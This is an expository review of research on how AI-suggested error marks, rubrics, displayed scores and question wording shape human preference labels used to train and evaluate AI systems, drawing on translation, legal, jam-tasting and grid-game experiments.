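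The means are well above the medians because a few raters kept far more false marks than the rest. One English–German rater kept 78.8% of them. If several people judge each translation, the others can outvote such a rater, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair.

Riley and colleagues had expected almost no one to keep the false marks. Real AI mistakes would probably be harder to reject, because an AI tends to mark phrases that look doubtful rather than random words. But these false marks appeared among genuine marks by the most thorough human rater, which may have made them more credible.

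The same study has the strongest evidence that AI marks can help. Riley and colleagues built a reference from translations that people had marked and rechecked without AI. They compared it with the work of other raters, who had started either from scratch or from AI marks. Those who started from AI marks matched the reference more closely in every comparison but one, which was a tie. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

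These experts used the marks differently from the raters in the earlier study. Working from scratch, they found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI did. Starting from AI marks, they deleted about a quarter of them and added roughly two new marks for every one the AI had made. They ended with about 2.5 marks per AI mark for Chinese–English and 2.8 for English–German, so the AI marks barely changed how many errors they reported, though they seem to have changed which ones they found. When raters mark few errors on their own, as in Zouhar and colleagues' unaided group, the AI marks largely determine the total.

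A second look helps even without AI. When raters reviewed their own marks, they added 30–41% more. Some of the apparent benefit of a hint might therefore come from making people check their work.

### AI suggestions in other labeling tasks

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, used a task that, unlike rating translations, has a simple answer key. Participants saw a table from a company report and a statement that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533", and decided whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled which were wrong.

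Each participant judged ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group, and four of the other seven were wrong. Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made a clear difference to how people judged the rest.

Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones. Their accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for participants who could reject a suggestion with one click, and this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Translation raters face a similar imbalance when keeping a mark takes no effort but moving it means deleting it and drawing a new one.

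Participants who had expressed more negative views of AI in an earlier survey were more accurate. Beck and colleagues attribute this to their catching more wrong suggestions, but these participants also rejected more correct ones. Because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, rejecting suggestions indiscriminately more often would raise accuracy. If a sceptic were ten percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, accuracy would rise by 10 × (4/7 − 3/7), or about 1.4 points. If 80% of the suggestions were right, the same tendency would lower accuracy by six points. The result therefore doesn't show that sceptics would make better raters with a good AI helper.

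Whether people caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on any of the conditions. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented values and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A rater checking an AI's marks on a chatbot answer might likewise catch a misquoted date and miss a flawed argument. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't measure over-reliance.

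*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccines. One group worked without help, another saw a list of themes that an AI had suggested, and a third saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form. The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 78 with a list and 66 with highlighted answers, though the aided groups also had to rate the suggestions.

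Aided participants felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the AI's. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unaided participants, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the shift. Many excerpts had more than one defensible label, and people may have accepted a plausible suggestion when they would have chosen a different label on their own. When Schroeder and colleagues used the aided labels to grade the AI, its measured performance rose significantly. GPT-4's first place in the translation study could have a similar cause, since in both cases people graded an AI after seeing its own suggestions.

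A smaller study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), found no such shift. Its 18 volunteers divided videos into events and labeled each event normal or abnormal. With AI suggestions, they took 23% less time on average and were more consistent with one another, and their work matched a human consensus about as well as unaided work did. But half of the people whose work went into that consensus had also seen the suggestions. If the AI moved them all in the same direction, it would have moved the consensus too, so the comparison could understate the shift. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and claim only that they saw no large shift.

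### Why agreement misleads

In all of these translation and video results, raters who saw the same suggestions agreed more. Zouhar and colleagues accept that this is partly mechanical. Agreement on scores calculated from the marks rose from 0.327 to 0.671, because many of the marks were ones the AI had given every rater. Zouhar and colleagues put more trust in the rise from 0.376 to 0.533 for scores that raters chose themselves. But those raters had also just looked at the same marks, which could still have led them to the same errors.

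Zouhar and colleagues also measured how reliably a small sample of segments reproduced the ranking from the full set. With ten segments, aided scores put about 84% of system pairs in the same order as the full set did, compared with 82% for unaided scores and 86% for GPT-4's marks alone. They point out that GPT-4 did well because it acts as a single rater, so its scores contain no disagreement between raters. Its result would be just as high if it consistently ranked the wrong system higher.

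A majority vote shows what shared errors can cost. Suppose three raters each choose the better of two answers correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Now give all three the same hint, which is right 60% of the time. Each rater is right 85% of the time when the hint is right and 50% when it is wrong. By the aided-accuracy formula, each rater's accuracy rises slightly, to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%. The majority does worse:

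- When the hint is right, the majority is right 93.9% of the time.
- When the hint is wrong, the majority is right 50% of the time, no better than one rater.
- Overall, the majority is right 0.6 × 93.9% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 76.4% of the time.

The final labels are two points less accurate with the hint, even though the chance that any two raters agree has risen from 58% to about 65%. Someone who looked only at individual accuracy and agreement would wrongly conclude that the hint had improved the data.

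The loss grows with more raters. If fifteen independent raters were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. With the shared hint, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because extra votes can't help on the 40% of pairs where the hint is wrong and the raters split evenly.

If each rater instead received a separate hint of the same quality, with independent errors, three raters would reach about 79.6%, better than with no hints. This is one reason to take marks from several models, though different models often make the same mistakes. Real raters aren't fully independent even without hints, because some pairs mislead nearly everyone. The unaided figures of 78.4% and 95% are therefore optimistic, and the loss of accuracy from a shared hint could be smaller.

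Beck and colleagues make the same point about earlier research. They note that many studies that found good results from AI-suggested labels measured quality by agreement. Work on grammatical labeling had already found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels than when they labeled from scratch.

### Better marks, and marks that come later

Newer models can mark errors better than GPT-4. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that finds error spans as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. More accurate marks are more likely to help raters, but may also give them less practice at spotting the remaining mistakes.

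Performance still depends heavily on the model and the method. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) tested four models with a single prompt each. They measured overlap with a score that penalizes both false marks and missed errors, with 1 being a perfect match. The models scored about 0.30 against human raters, while human raters scored 0.45 against one another. The models were especially weak on minor errors, which matter most when comparing two good translations.

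The models' clearest failure was in Arabic. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters consistently gave these a zero, as their instructions required. The models received the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. If such models marked errors for raters, they would probably leave these translations unmarked. A rater might still notice the wrong variety of Arabic, but every rater would start with the same false impression that the translation was good.

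Designers can reduce anchoring by showing raters the AI's opinion only after they have recorded their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labeled short texts by what the texts revealed about the speaker before seeing the AI's labels. The AI still caught some omissions. For example, people had failed to label a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. This approach takes more time, since the rater has to do the whole task before getting any help.

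Seeing an earlier judgment before rating can sometimes help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores affect AI raters, mentions research in which such scores helped people with noisy judgment use a scale more consistently.

Raters can also use another translation as a point of reference instead of an AI's opinion. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in up to four English-to-Japanese translations side by side, with no AI marks. With three on screen, raters took 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. A translation scored about half a point lower beside stronger ones, a bias too small to matter much for the ranking.

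WMT (2026) planned to adopt side-by-side rating for its 2026 competition. This makes translation rating more like a comparison query and would let researchers test AI marks on both outputs at once. In the Moon example, a mark on "1968" would help raters choose the accurate answer. A false mark on the other answer's "1969" could cancel that benefit, even for a rater who checked both dates, by leaving only the impression that each answer had a problem.

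## Asking for judgments attribute by attribute

A rubric only lists qualities for the rater to score. Unlike the AI marks in the translation studies, which pointed to particular words, it contains no information about the two answers on the screen. But whoever wrote it chose which qualities count, so it is less neutral than it can look.

### From attribute scores to a preference label

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from education research in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Raters using a holistic rubric give one judgment that covers all the criteria, while raters using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately.

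Developers who use an analytic rubric still need a single preference label. They can ask the rater to pick the better answer after filling in the scores, in which case the rater decides how much each score matters. Or they can skip the final choice and calculate a total for each answer:

total = w1 × (first score) + w2 × (second score) + …

The weights w1, w2 and so on add up to 1. Suppose answer A scores 8 out of 10 on accuracy and 5 on style, while answer B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A wins by 6.5 to 6.0. Because A leads by three points on accuracy and trails by two on style, A wins whenever accuracy has more than 2 / (3 + 2), or 40%, of the weight. If a developer gave accuracy 35%, B would win with the same scores.

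Huynh and colleagues compared essays without weighting the criteria. They counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule gives no label for a pair like A and B, where each answer is better on at least one criterion.

### The case for judging the parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students estimation problems with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Some students estimated the answer directly. Others estimated parts of the problem, such as the population, the share of people who smoked, the amount each smoker used and the share of the crop exported. Simple arithmetic then combined these estimates into an answer.

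The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate five times too high or five times too low counts as 5, and a perfect estimate counts as 1. The results are medians for one group of 50 students.

| Quantity to estimate | Direct | From parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 18.0 | 7.4 |
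| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831.3 | 147.8 |

Across all three groups of students, estimating from parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and was significantly more accurate in nine. It helped most on the problems people knew least about. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that estimating from parts had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others.

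These results only partly apply to comparison queries. Tobacco use equals population times the share of smokers times the amount per smoker, but no such formula combines accuracy and tone into the quality of an answer. The researchers also chose parts that people knew something about. In a small side test, 11 students who broke up the problems themselves did worse than 11 who were given ready-made parts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it would make sense if much of the benefit came from a good choice of parts.

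In a 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter but poor at combining them in their heads. Adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often beat experts' overall judgments in tasks such as predicting how well students would do in graduate school. On this view, raters should score each attribute, and a formula should combine the scores to choose between the outputs.

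Equal weights work well mainly when good qualities tend to go together, since most reasonable weights then give the same ranking. On a pair like A and B, where accuracy and style conflict, the label depends on the weights. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* notes that researchers have long disagreed about how much the weighting method matters. Dawes could also check the predictions against what later happened to the students, which isn't possible with questions of taste.

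A more direct argument for rubrics is that raters overlook things. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers check chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source text lowered it far less. Raters notice a refusal immediately but have to look up facts, so asking them to rate accuracy separately could prompt a check that many would otherwise skip.

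### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on 51 practising lawyers. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each of 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting a contract clause in a client's favour. The model's instructions asked for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness.

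The lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task they scored the three answers one at a time, using a detailed rubric that legal experts had written. On the next they compared the answers in pairs, without a rubric. The reference label for each pair was the answer from the higher quality level.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
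| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Match with the intended ranking after pooling raters | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row, so the rubric scores were barely better than chance. The last row is a rank correlation, so 1 would be a perfect match. Pooling cancelled most of the random errors in the lawyers' comparisons, but it couldn't correct the rubric's ranking, which hardly matched the intended one.

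When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer usually scored higher. This suggests the problem was mainly that the criteria were too coarse to separate the answers, rather than that they were misleading.

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers might have favoured length rather than quality. To test this, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% in the original pairs. If length helped the longer answer equally in both versions, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two figures.

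That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Most of the advantage of unaided comparison may therefore have come from length. But a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis, so favouring length isn't always a mistake. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so nobody knows how far length influenced those scores.

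The reference labels also have a weakness, because they record what the model was told to write. An AI rater, GPT-5.4, preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times in 100. A rubric that rewarded something else lawyers value, such as avoiding invented cases, would look inaccurate when compared with these labels.

The two methods also differed in how many answers the lawyers saw at once, which was one with the rubric and two without it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examined that difference among experts who judged aesthetic quality. Their rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs than when they scored items one at a time. Some experts gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, while others did so 81% of the time. So the lawyers might have done better with the same rubric if they had filled it in for two answers side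 by side.

Yang and colleagues can't say whether comparisons or rubric scoring produced more agreement among lawyers. In the comparisons, a lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, but the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers. The rubric scores had a moderate reliability of 0.442, which is on a different scale and comes from the 206 answers that more than one lawyer happened to score. Higher agreement would have been weak evidence for either method anyway. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI raters agree more with one another on one dataset, but not with people.

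*RubricBench* (2026) did test rubrics in comparison queries. Two experienced raters judged the same 100 pairs with rubrics written by people and with rubrics from Google's Gemini model. Their accuracy was 92.0% with the human rubrics and 61.0% with the AI ones. Because the raters and pairs were the same, the content of the rubrics seems to account for most of the gap. But the raters never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether the human rubrics improved their accuracy, the AI rubrics reduced it, or both.

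Neither experiment shows the same pairs side by side to two groups, one with a rubric and one without. Yang and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, in which the rubric guides the comparison but doesn't produce the score.

### Halo effects

Separate scores are useful only if raters judge the attributes separately. A halo effect occurs when someone's overall impression of a thing influences their judgment of its individual qualities. A rater who likes an answer may give it 8 for accuracy, 8 for completeness and 9 for tone without checking much. The three scores then look like separate evidence but all record the same overall impression.

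Hosking and colleagues found signs that a fault in one attribute can affect how raters judge others. On some trials, one of the two answers had been written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but has no reason to contain more false statements, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that raters first formed a low opinion of the answer and then assumed it had other faults.

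Tone had a similar effect. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contained factual errors.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported | Researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
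| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The instructions had asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between what they found and what the crowdworkers reported is much too large to be chance. The models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the finding is about errors that raters missed, and current models can sound just as confident.

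Adding an accuracy box to the form would have made things worse here, because the assertive answers would have earned the highest accuracy scores. A developer would then have had a specific, documented but wrong reason to prefer them. In the Moon example, A's warm and confident tone could raise its accuracy score as well as its tone score unless the rater looks up the year.

### Splitting an attribute raises its weight

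In the earlier pair, A scores 8 on accuracy and 5 on style, and B scores 5 and 7. Suppose the developer replaces "style" with two boxes, "tone" and "format", and in both the rater gives each answer the score it previously got for style.

| Rubric | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, style | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 | (5 + 7) / 2 = 6.0 | A |
| Accuracy, tone, format | (8 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6.0 | (5 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 6.33 | B |

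The answers and the rater's opinions of them are the same, but the preference label changes because accuracy's share of the weight has fallen from a half to a third, below the 40% that A needs to win. Halo effects make such double counting likely, since one favourable impression of B's style can raise B's scores on both attributes.

The developer can prevent this particular reversal by fixing the total weight of each group of attributes before dividing it among them. If accuracy keeps 50% and tone and format get 25% each, A again wins 6.5 to 6.0.

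People make the same mistake when they set the weights themselves. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives using as few as three attributes or as many as six, and asked people to weight the attributes. People gave an objective significantly more total weight when it was described in more detail. If someone thinks style deserves 40% of the weight and style is split into tone and format, those two weights should add up to 40%, but they would tend to add up to more.

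This happened with several ways of asking for weights. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgments, which modestly supports letting the rater make the final choice. A rater who fills in one box for accuracy and three for style, then chooses freely, may still feel that the task is mostly about style, but is not forced to give style more weight.

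An attribute's weight should also depend on how far apart its best and worst scores are. If the lowest accuracy score means "one minor slip" in one rubric and "mostly invented" in another, accuracy should carry more weight in the second, where the scale covers a much bigger difference. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. A developer who reuses old weights with a new scale could change the outcome without meaning to.

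### The jam experiment

Filling in a rubric may also change the preference it is meant to record. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that ranged from good to bad according to trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their university major.

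The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for the students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysis draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, even if they had little to do with how good it tasted, and that the students then based their ratings on the reasons they had found.

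A second, less often cited experiment is closer to a rubric. Of 243 students choosing college courses, some analyzed their reasons, and others went through all the information about the courses and rated how much each item influenced them. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) reports that rating every item did more harm than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who consider every attribute notice that each option has good and bad points, so their ratings move towards the middle. In a comparison query, this would shrink the gap between the two answers' ratings and make the choice depend more on chance.

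Critics have found several weaknesses in the jam experiment. The MIT Press Reader points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have been describing flavours they no longer remembered well. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five students are too few to show much. Forgetting is less of a problem for raters of text, because they can reread the answers.

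The students' reasons also matched their own ratings closely, perhaps because they expected someone to check for consistency. In a teaching version of the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel reduce the pressure to be consistent by discarding the written reasons and collecting the ratings anonymously.

A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike also hasn't necessarily made an error. The drop from 0.55 to 0.11 shows that giving reasons changed the ratings, but not that it made them worse.

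Later experiments on other tasks gave mixed results. Thorsteinson and Withrow showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, and one group then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against them. That group's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of students who rated the apartments immediately. In earlier work that the same article reviews, people who gave reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games, a result that is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste because the games had real winners.

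The effect seems to depend on the kind of task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that reasoning explicitly made people less accurate on a task that called for intuition and more accurate on one that called for analysis. Armstrong and colleagues' estimation problems also call for analysis, and breaking them into parts helped.

A comparison query usually mixes both kinds. A rater can check whether the Moon landing took place in 1968 or 1969, and a box that makes them look it up should help. Judging how pleasant an answer is to read is more like judging the taste of jam. A rater who has to score "warmth", "flow" and "engagement" may produce three defensible numbers but a worse overall judgment than their first impression. No experiment described here tests this directly on chatbot answers, but this possibility is a reason to give each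 checkable matter its own box and keep style as a single one.

### Which criteria count, and how much

The checklist in Hosking and colleagues' study seems to have changed which model scored higher. Raters who gave only an overall score rated the model Falcon slightly above MPT (3.79 to 3.76), while those who first checked for errors rated MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66). Raters had reported that Falcon's answers went off topic about three times as often as MPT's and broke formatting requirements more than four times as often, though they contained slightly fewer factual errors. The differences in overall score are small enough to be chance, but the shift toward MPT is what one would expect if the checklist made raters give more weight to relevance and formatting.

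Hosking and colleagues offer different evidence of priming. Overall scores followed the reported errors more closely when the same people gave both. Halo effects could produce the same pattern, since someone who dislikes an answer may both report more errors and give it a low score. Even if the checklist influenced raters, whether it improved their judgments depends on how much formatting should count, which can't be determined from the data.

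Changing the criteria can have a larger effect. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean literature graded 24 AI-written essays and six student essays on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, mainly because they did well on formal features and organization. Student essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on the two criteria for creativity and the one for natural Korean phrasing. Giving those three criteria more points would have narrowed the gap. The graders also agreed least about them, so a developer who dropped unreliable criteria to improve agreement would remove the ones on which the students did best.

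Two established rubrics can contain opposite instructions. In the essay datasets that Huynh and colleagues used, one rubric has a separate score for conventions, such as spelling, while the other requires raters to ignore them. A rater could therefore correctly prefer one essay under the first rubric and the other essay under the second.

Writing a good rubric in advance is also hard because of "criteria drift". The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes research on this problem, in which people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they see. A fixed rubric may leave out something raters have rightly learned to look for, but if raters can change the rubric as they go, early and late labels follow different standards.

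The same post proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer to each request needs, and that an AI then look for them in the outputs. For the Moon question, the list might contain the year of the landing and what the astronauts did on the surface. Every rater would then have to consider A's wrong date, but the list wouldn't include A's warmth, which some users would value.

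## Showing a measure or changing the question

With a rubric, raters have to produce the scores themselves. A developer could instead show them a precomputed score beside each output, or reword the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments with both approaches in a simple computer game, where the researchers could calculate exactly how good each option was. They set out to influence the preference labels and regard that influence as an improvement.

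### Two ways to score a route

People in these experiments compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. In a simplified version of the game, each move costs one point, each coin adds one point but only once, and reaching the destination adds 50 points and ends the game. The van starts five moves from the destination. Route A makes three moves straight towards it, while route B makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up two coins.

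| Route | Points collected | Moves still needed | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 8 | 41 | 4 |

Points collected, which the researchers call partial return, favour B. Regret measures how far a route falls short of the best possible decisions, and it favours A. From the start, the best possible final score is 50 − 5 = 45. After route A, the van can still finish with 45, so the route's regret is zero. After route B, the van can finish with at most −1 − 8 + 50 = 41, so the route's regret is four.

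An algorithm that learns from preference labels has to assume that raters judge either by points or by regret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's two-point lead means that 88% of raters prefer B, while a regret gap of four means that 98% prefer A. If the algorithm assumes points but the raters judge by regret, most of them pick A. Both routes have three moves, so the algorithm can attribute that choice only to the coins, and it gives them a negative value.

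Luck also affects the two measures differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a lottery ticket. Someone who judges by points will prefer a route on which the ticket wins, even if buying it was a poor decision.

### Three ways to shift the labels

Everyone learned the rules and the point values before comparing routes. In the first experiment, 39 people saw the points for each route, 43 saw the regret and 42 saw neither. The researchers asked all three groups, "Which shows better behavior?" and didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.

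In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. The researchers then asked them which route scored higher on that measure, while a control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A follow-up used the same training but collected the labels in a new game with a spaceship and different point values.

The third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour points, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret.

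The table gives the share of labels that matched each measure.

| Intervention | Measure | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
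| Question wording | Points | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All three groups in the first experiment had learned what both measures meant while practising the game. Showing raters one of the measures still moved their labels towards it, by about 27 percentage points for the points measure and 20 for regret. Some of that shift may come from the groups judging different mixes of pairs. In a second batch of pairs, one route ended early, either at the destination or by hitting a sheep (a loss of 50 points). This batch supplied about 21% of the control group's pairs, but 46% of the points group's and 41% of the regret group's. The researchers also discarded anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep, so nobody left in the data got those pairs wrong. In the later experiments all groups judged the same pairs, so this problem doesn't arise.

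Training in points carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at working out the measure (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for people trained in points). Training in regret also had less room to help, because the control group's labels matched regret 73% of the time without it.

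People adopted the points measure without being convinced by it. Those trained in the original game gave an average of 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the route with more points was better, while those trained in regret gave 6.3 on the corresponding question. But the two groups followed their assigned measures equally often, so a developer could not tell from the labels alone that one group had doubts.

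Rewording the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only for points. The tests also treat every label as independent, although each person supplied up to 50, so a few unusual people could have produced the result. The researchers replaced 33 of the 60 recruits for failing the comprehension and attention checks. Ordinary raters might respond differently from the careful minority who remained.

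The effect of a question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this to favour a third measure, the change in expected final score, which includes good and bad luck along the way. The question did not significantly move labels towards that measure, but it did significantly move them towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wording in the main experiment by voting on their own suggestions. Developers who write instructions for raters probably do much the same, and this result suggests they should test the wording on raters first.

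### What the algorithm learned from the labels

The researchers then used each group's labels to fit reward functions, which assign points to events in the game. They worked out the best way for the van to drive under each function and scored that driving by the game's real points. They called a result near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving.

When the algorithm assumed the measure that people had seen on the screen, their labels led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels at almost every dataset size. This held for both measures. Training people in regret also helped in both games. Training them in points helped in the new game, but in the original game the resulting reward functions performed comparatively poorly, even though 75.5% of the labels matched the measure.

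The likely reason is that such labels can't always show whether a move gains or loses points. If both routes have three moves, adding ten points to every move adds 30 to each total and leaves the difference unchanged. The labels therefore fit both a game in which each move loses one point and a game in which each move earns nine. In the second game, the best strategy is to drive around forever. Pairs in which one route reaches the destination early can distinguish the two games, because the routes then have different numbers of moves. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with labels calculated by formula, the results improved for every group.

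Training in regret did not increase the share of matching labels in the new game, and neither did the question about decision-making, yet in both cases the algorithm learned better reward functions than it did from the control labels. The researchers judged these improvements from graphs rather than significance tests, and with so few participants, chance could explain them. In any case, how closely labels follow the intended measure is a poor guide to how useful they will be for training.

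### When influence counts as an improvement

The researchers say they change only how people turn their goals into labels, not the goals themselves. On this view, a label is better if it fits the assumptions built into the algorithm. Someone who prefers route A and someone who reports that B has collected more points may want the same thing from the van. The second person is answering a narrower question, and an algorithm designed for answers to that question will interpret the label correctly.

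This argument holds only if the displayed measure is the right one. In the game it was right, in the sense that the researchers set the point values, taught them to everyone and calculated both numbers from them. They also had reasons to prefer regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited labels based on regret identify a reward function with the same best strategies as the true one, while labels based on points may not. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that people rarely judge by points alone, because where a route starts, where it ends and how lucky it was nearly always affect their preference.

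Nobody has point values for chatbot answers. A number shown beside an answer would have to be a stand-in, such as a count of facts, a readability score or another AI's estimate of quality. If raters followed it as readily as people followed the numbers in the game, the reward model would largely learn the stand-in. A developer who could calculate the right measure could train on it directly and wouldn't need raters. Showing a number makes more sense when it measures one quality that raters find hard to judge, and they still have to weigh that quality against the others.

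The labels also can't show that a developer chose the wrong number. On the first screen, 75.3% of labels matched points in one group and 75.8% matched regret in the other, although the two measures often favour opposite routes. Both datasets would have looked equally good to someone who checked only how well the labels fitted the assumption. When nobody knows the right measure, only outside evidence, such as how well the trained system performs, can show whether the display helped.

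The dataset also has to record the narrower question with each label. If raters answer "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the dataset records only "B preferred", a later user may mistake this for an overall preference. The researchers suggest collecting separate datasets for different measures. For example, a dataset based on points would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and one based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

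The contrast between points and regret matters less for most chatbot training, where raters compare single replies instead of sequences of decisions. The researchers expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. A number printed beside a chatbot answer might sway raters in a similar way, though the people in the game had learned to understand the numbers they saw. Raters of chatbot answers would usually have less information to check the number against.

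### Choosing and rejecting

The route experiments changed the subject of the question. Researchers can also reverse the question, so that people reject an option instead of choosing one. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir presented two options and had some people choose one and others reject one. One option was "enriched", with more good features and more bad ones, and the other was unremarkable. The first Moon answer is enriched in this sense because it is warm and detailed but has the wrong year.

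If 60% of people would choose the enriched option, 40% should reject it when asked which option to reject. Shafir found that the two shares could add up to more than 100%. The proposed explanation is that people look for good features when choosing and bad ones when rejecting. A developer who asked raters "Which answer is worse?" and reversed the labels would get different data from one who asked which was better.

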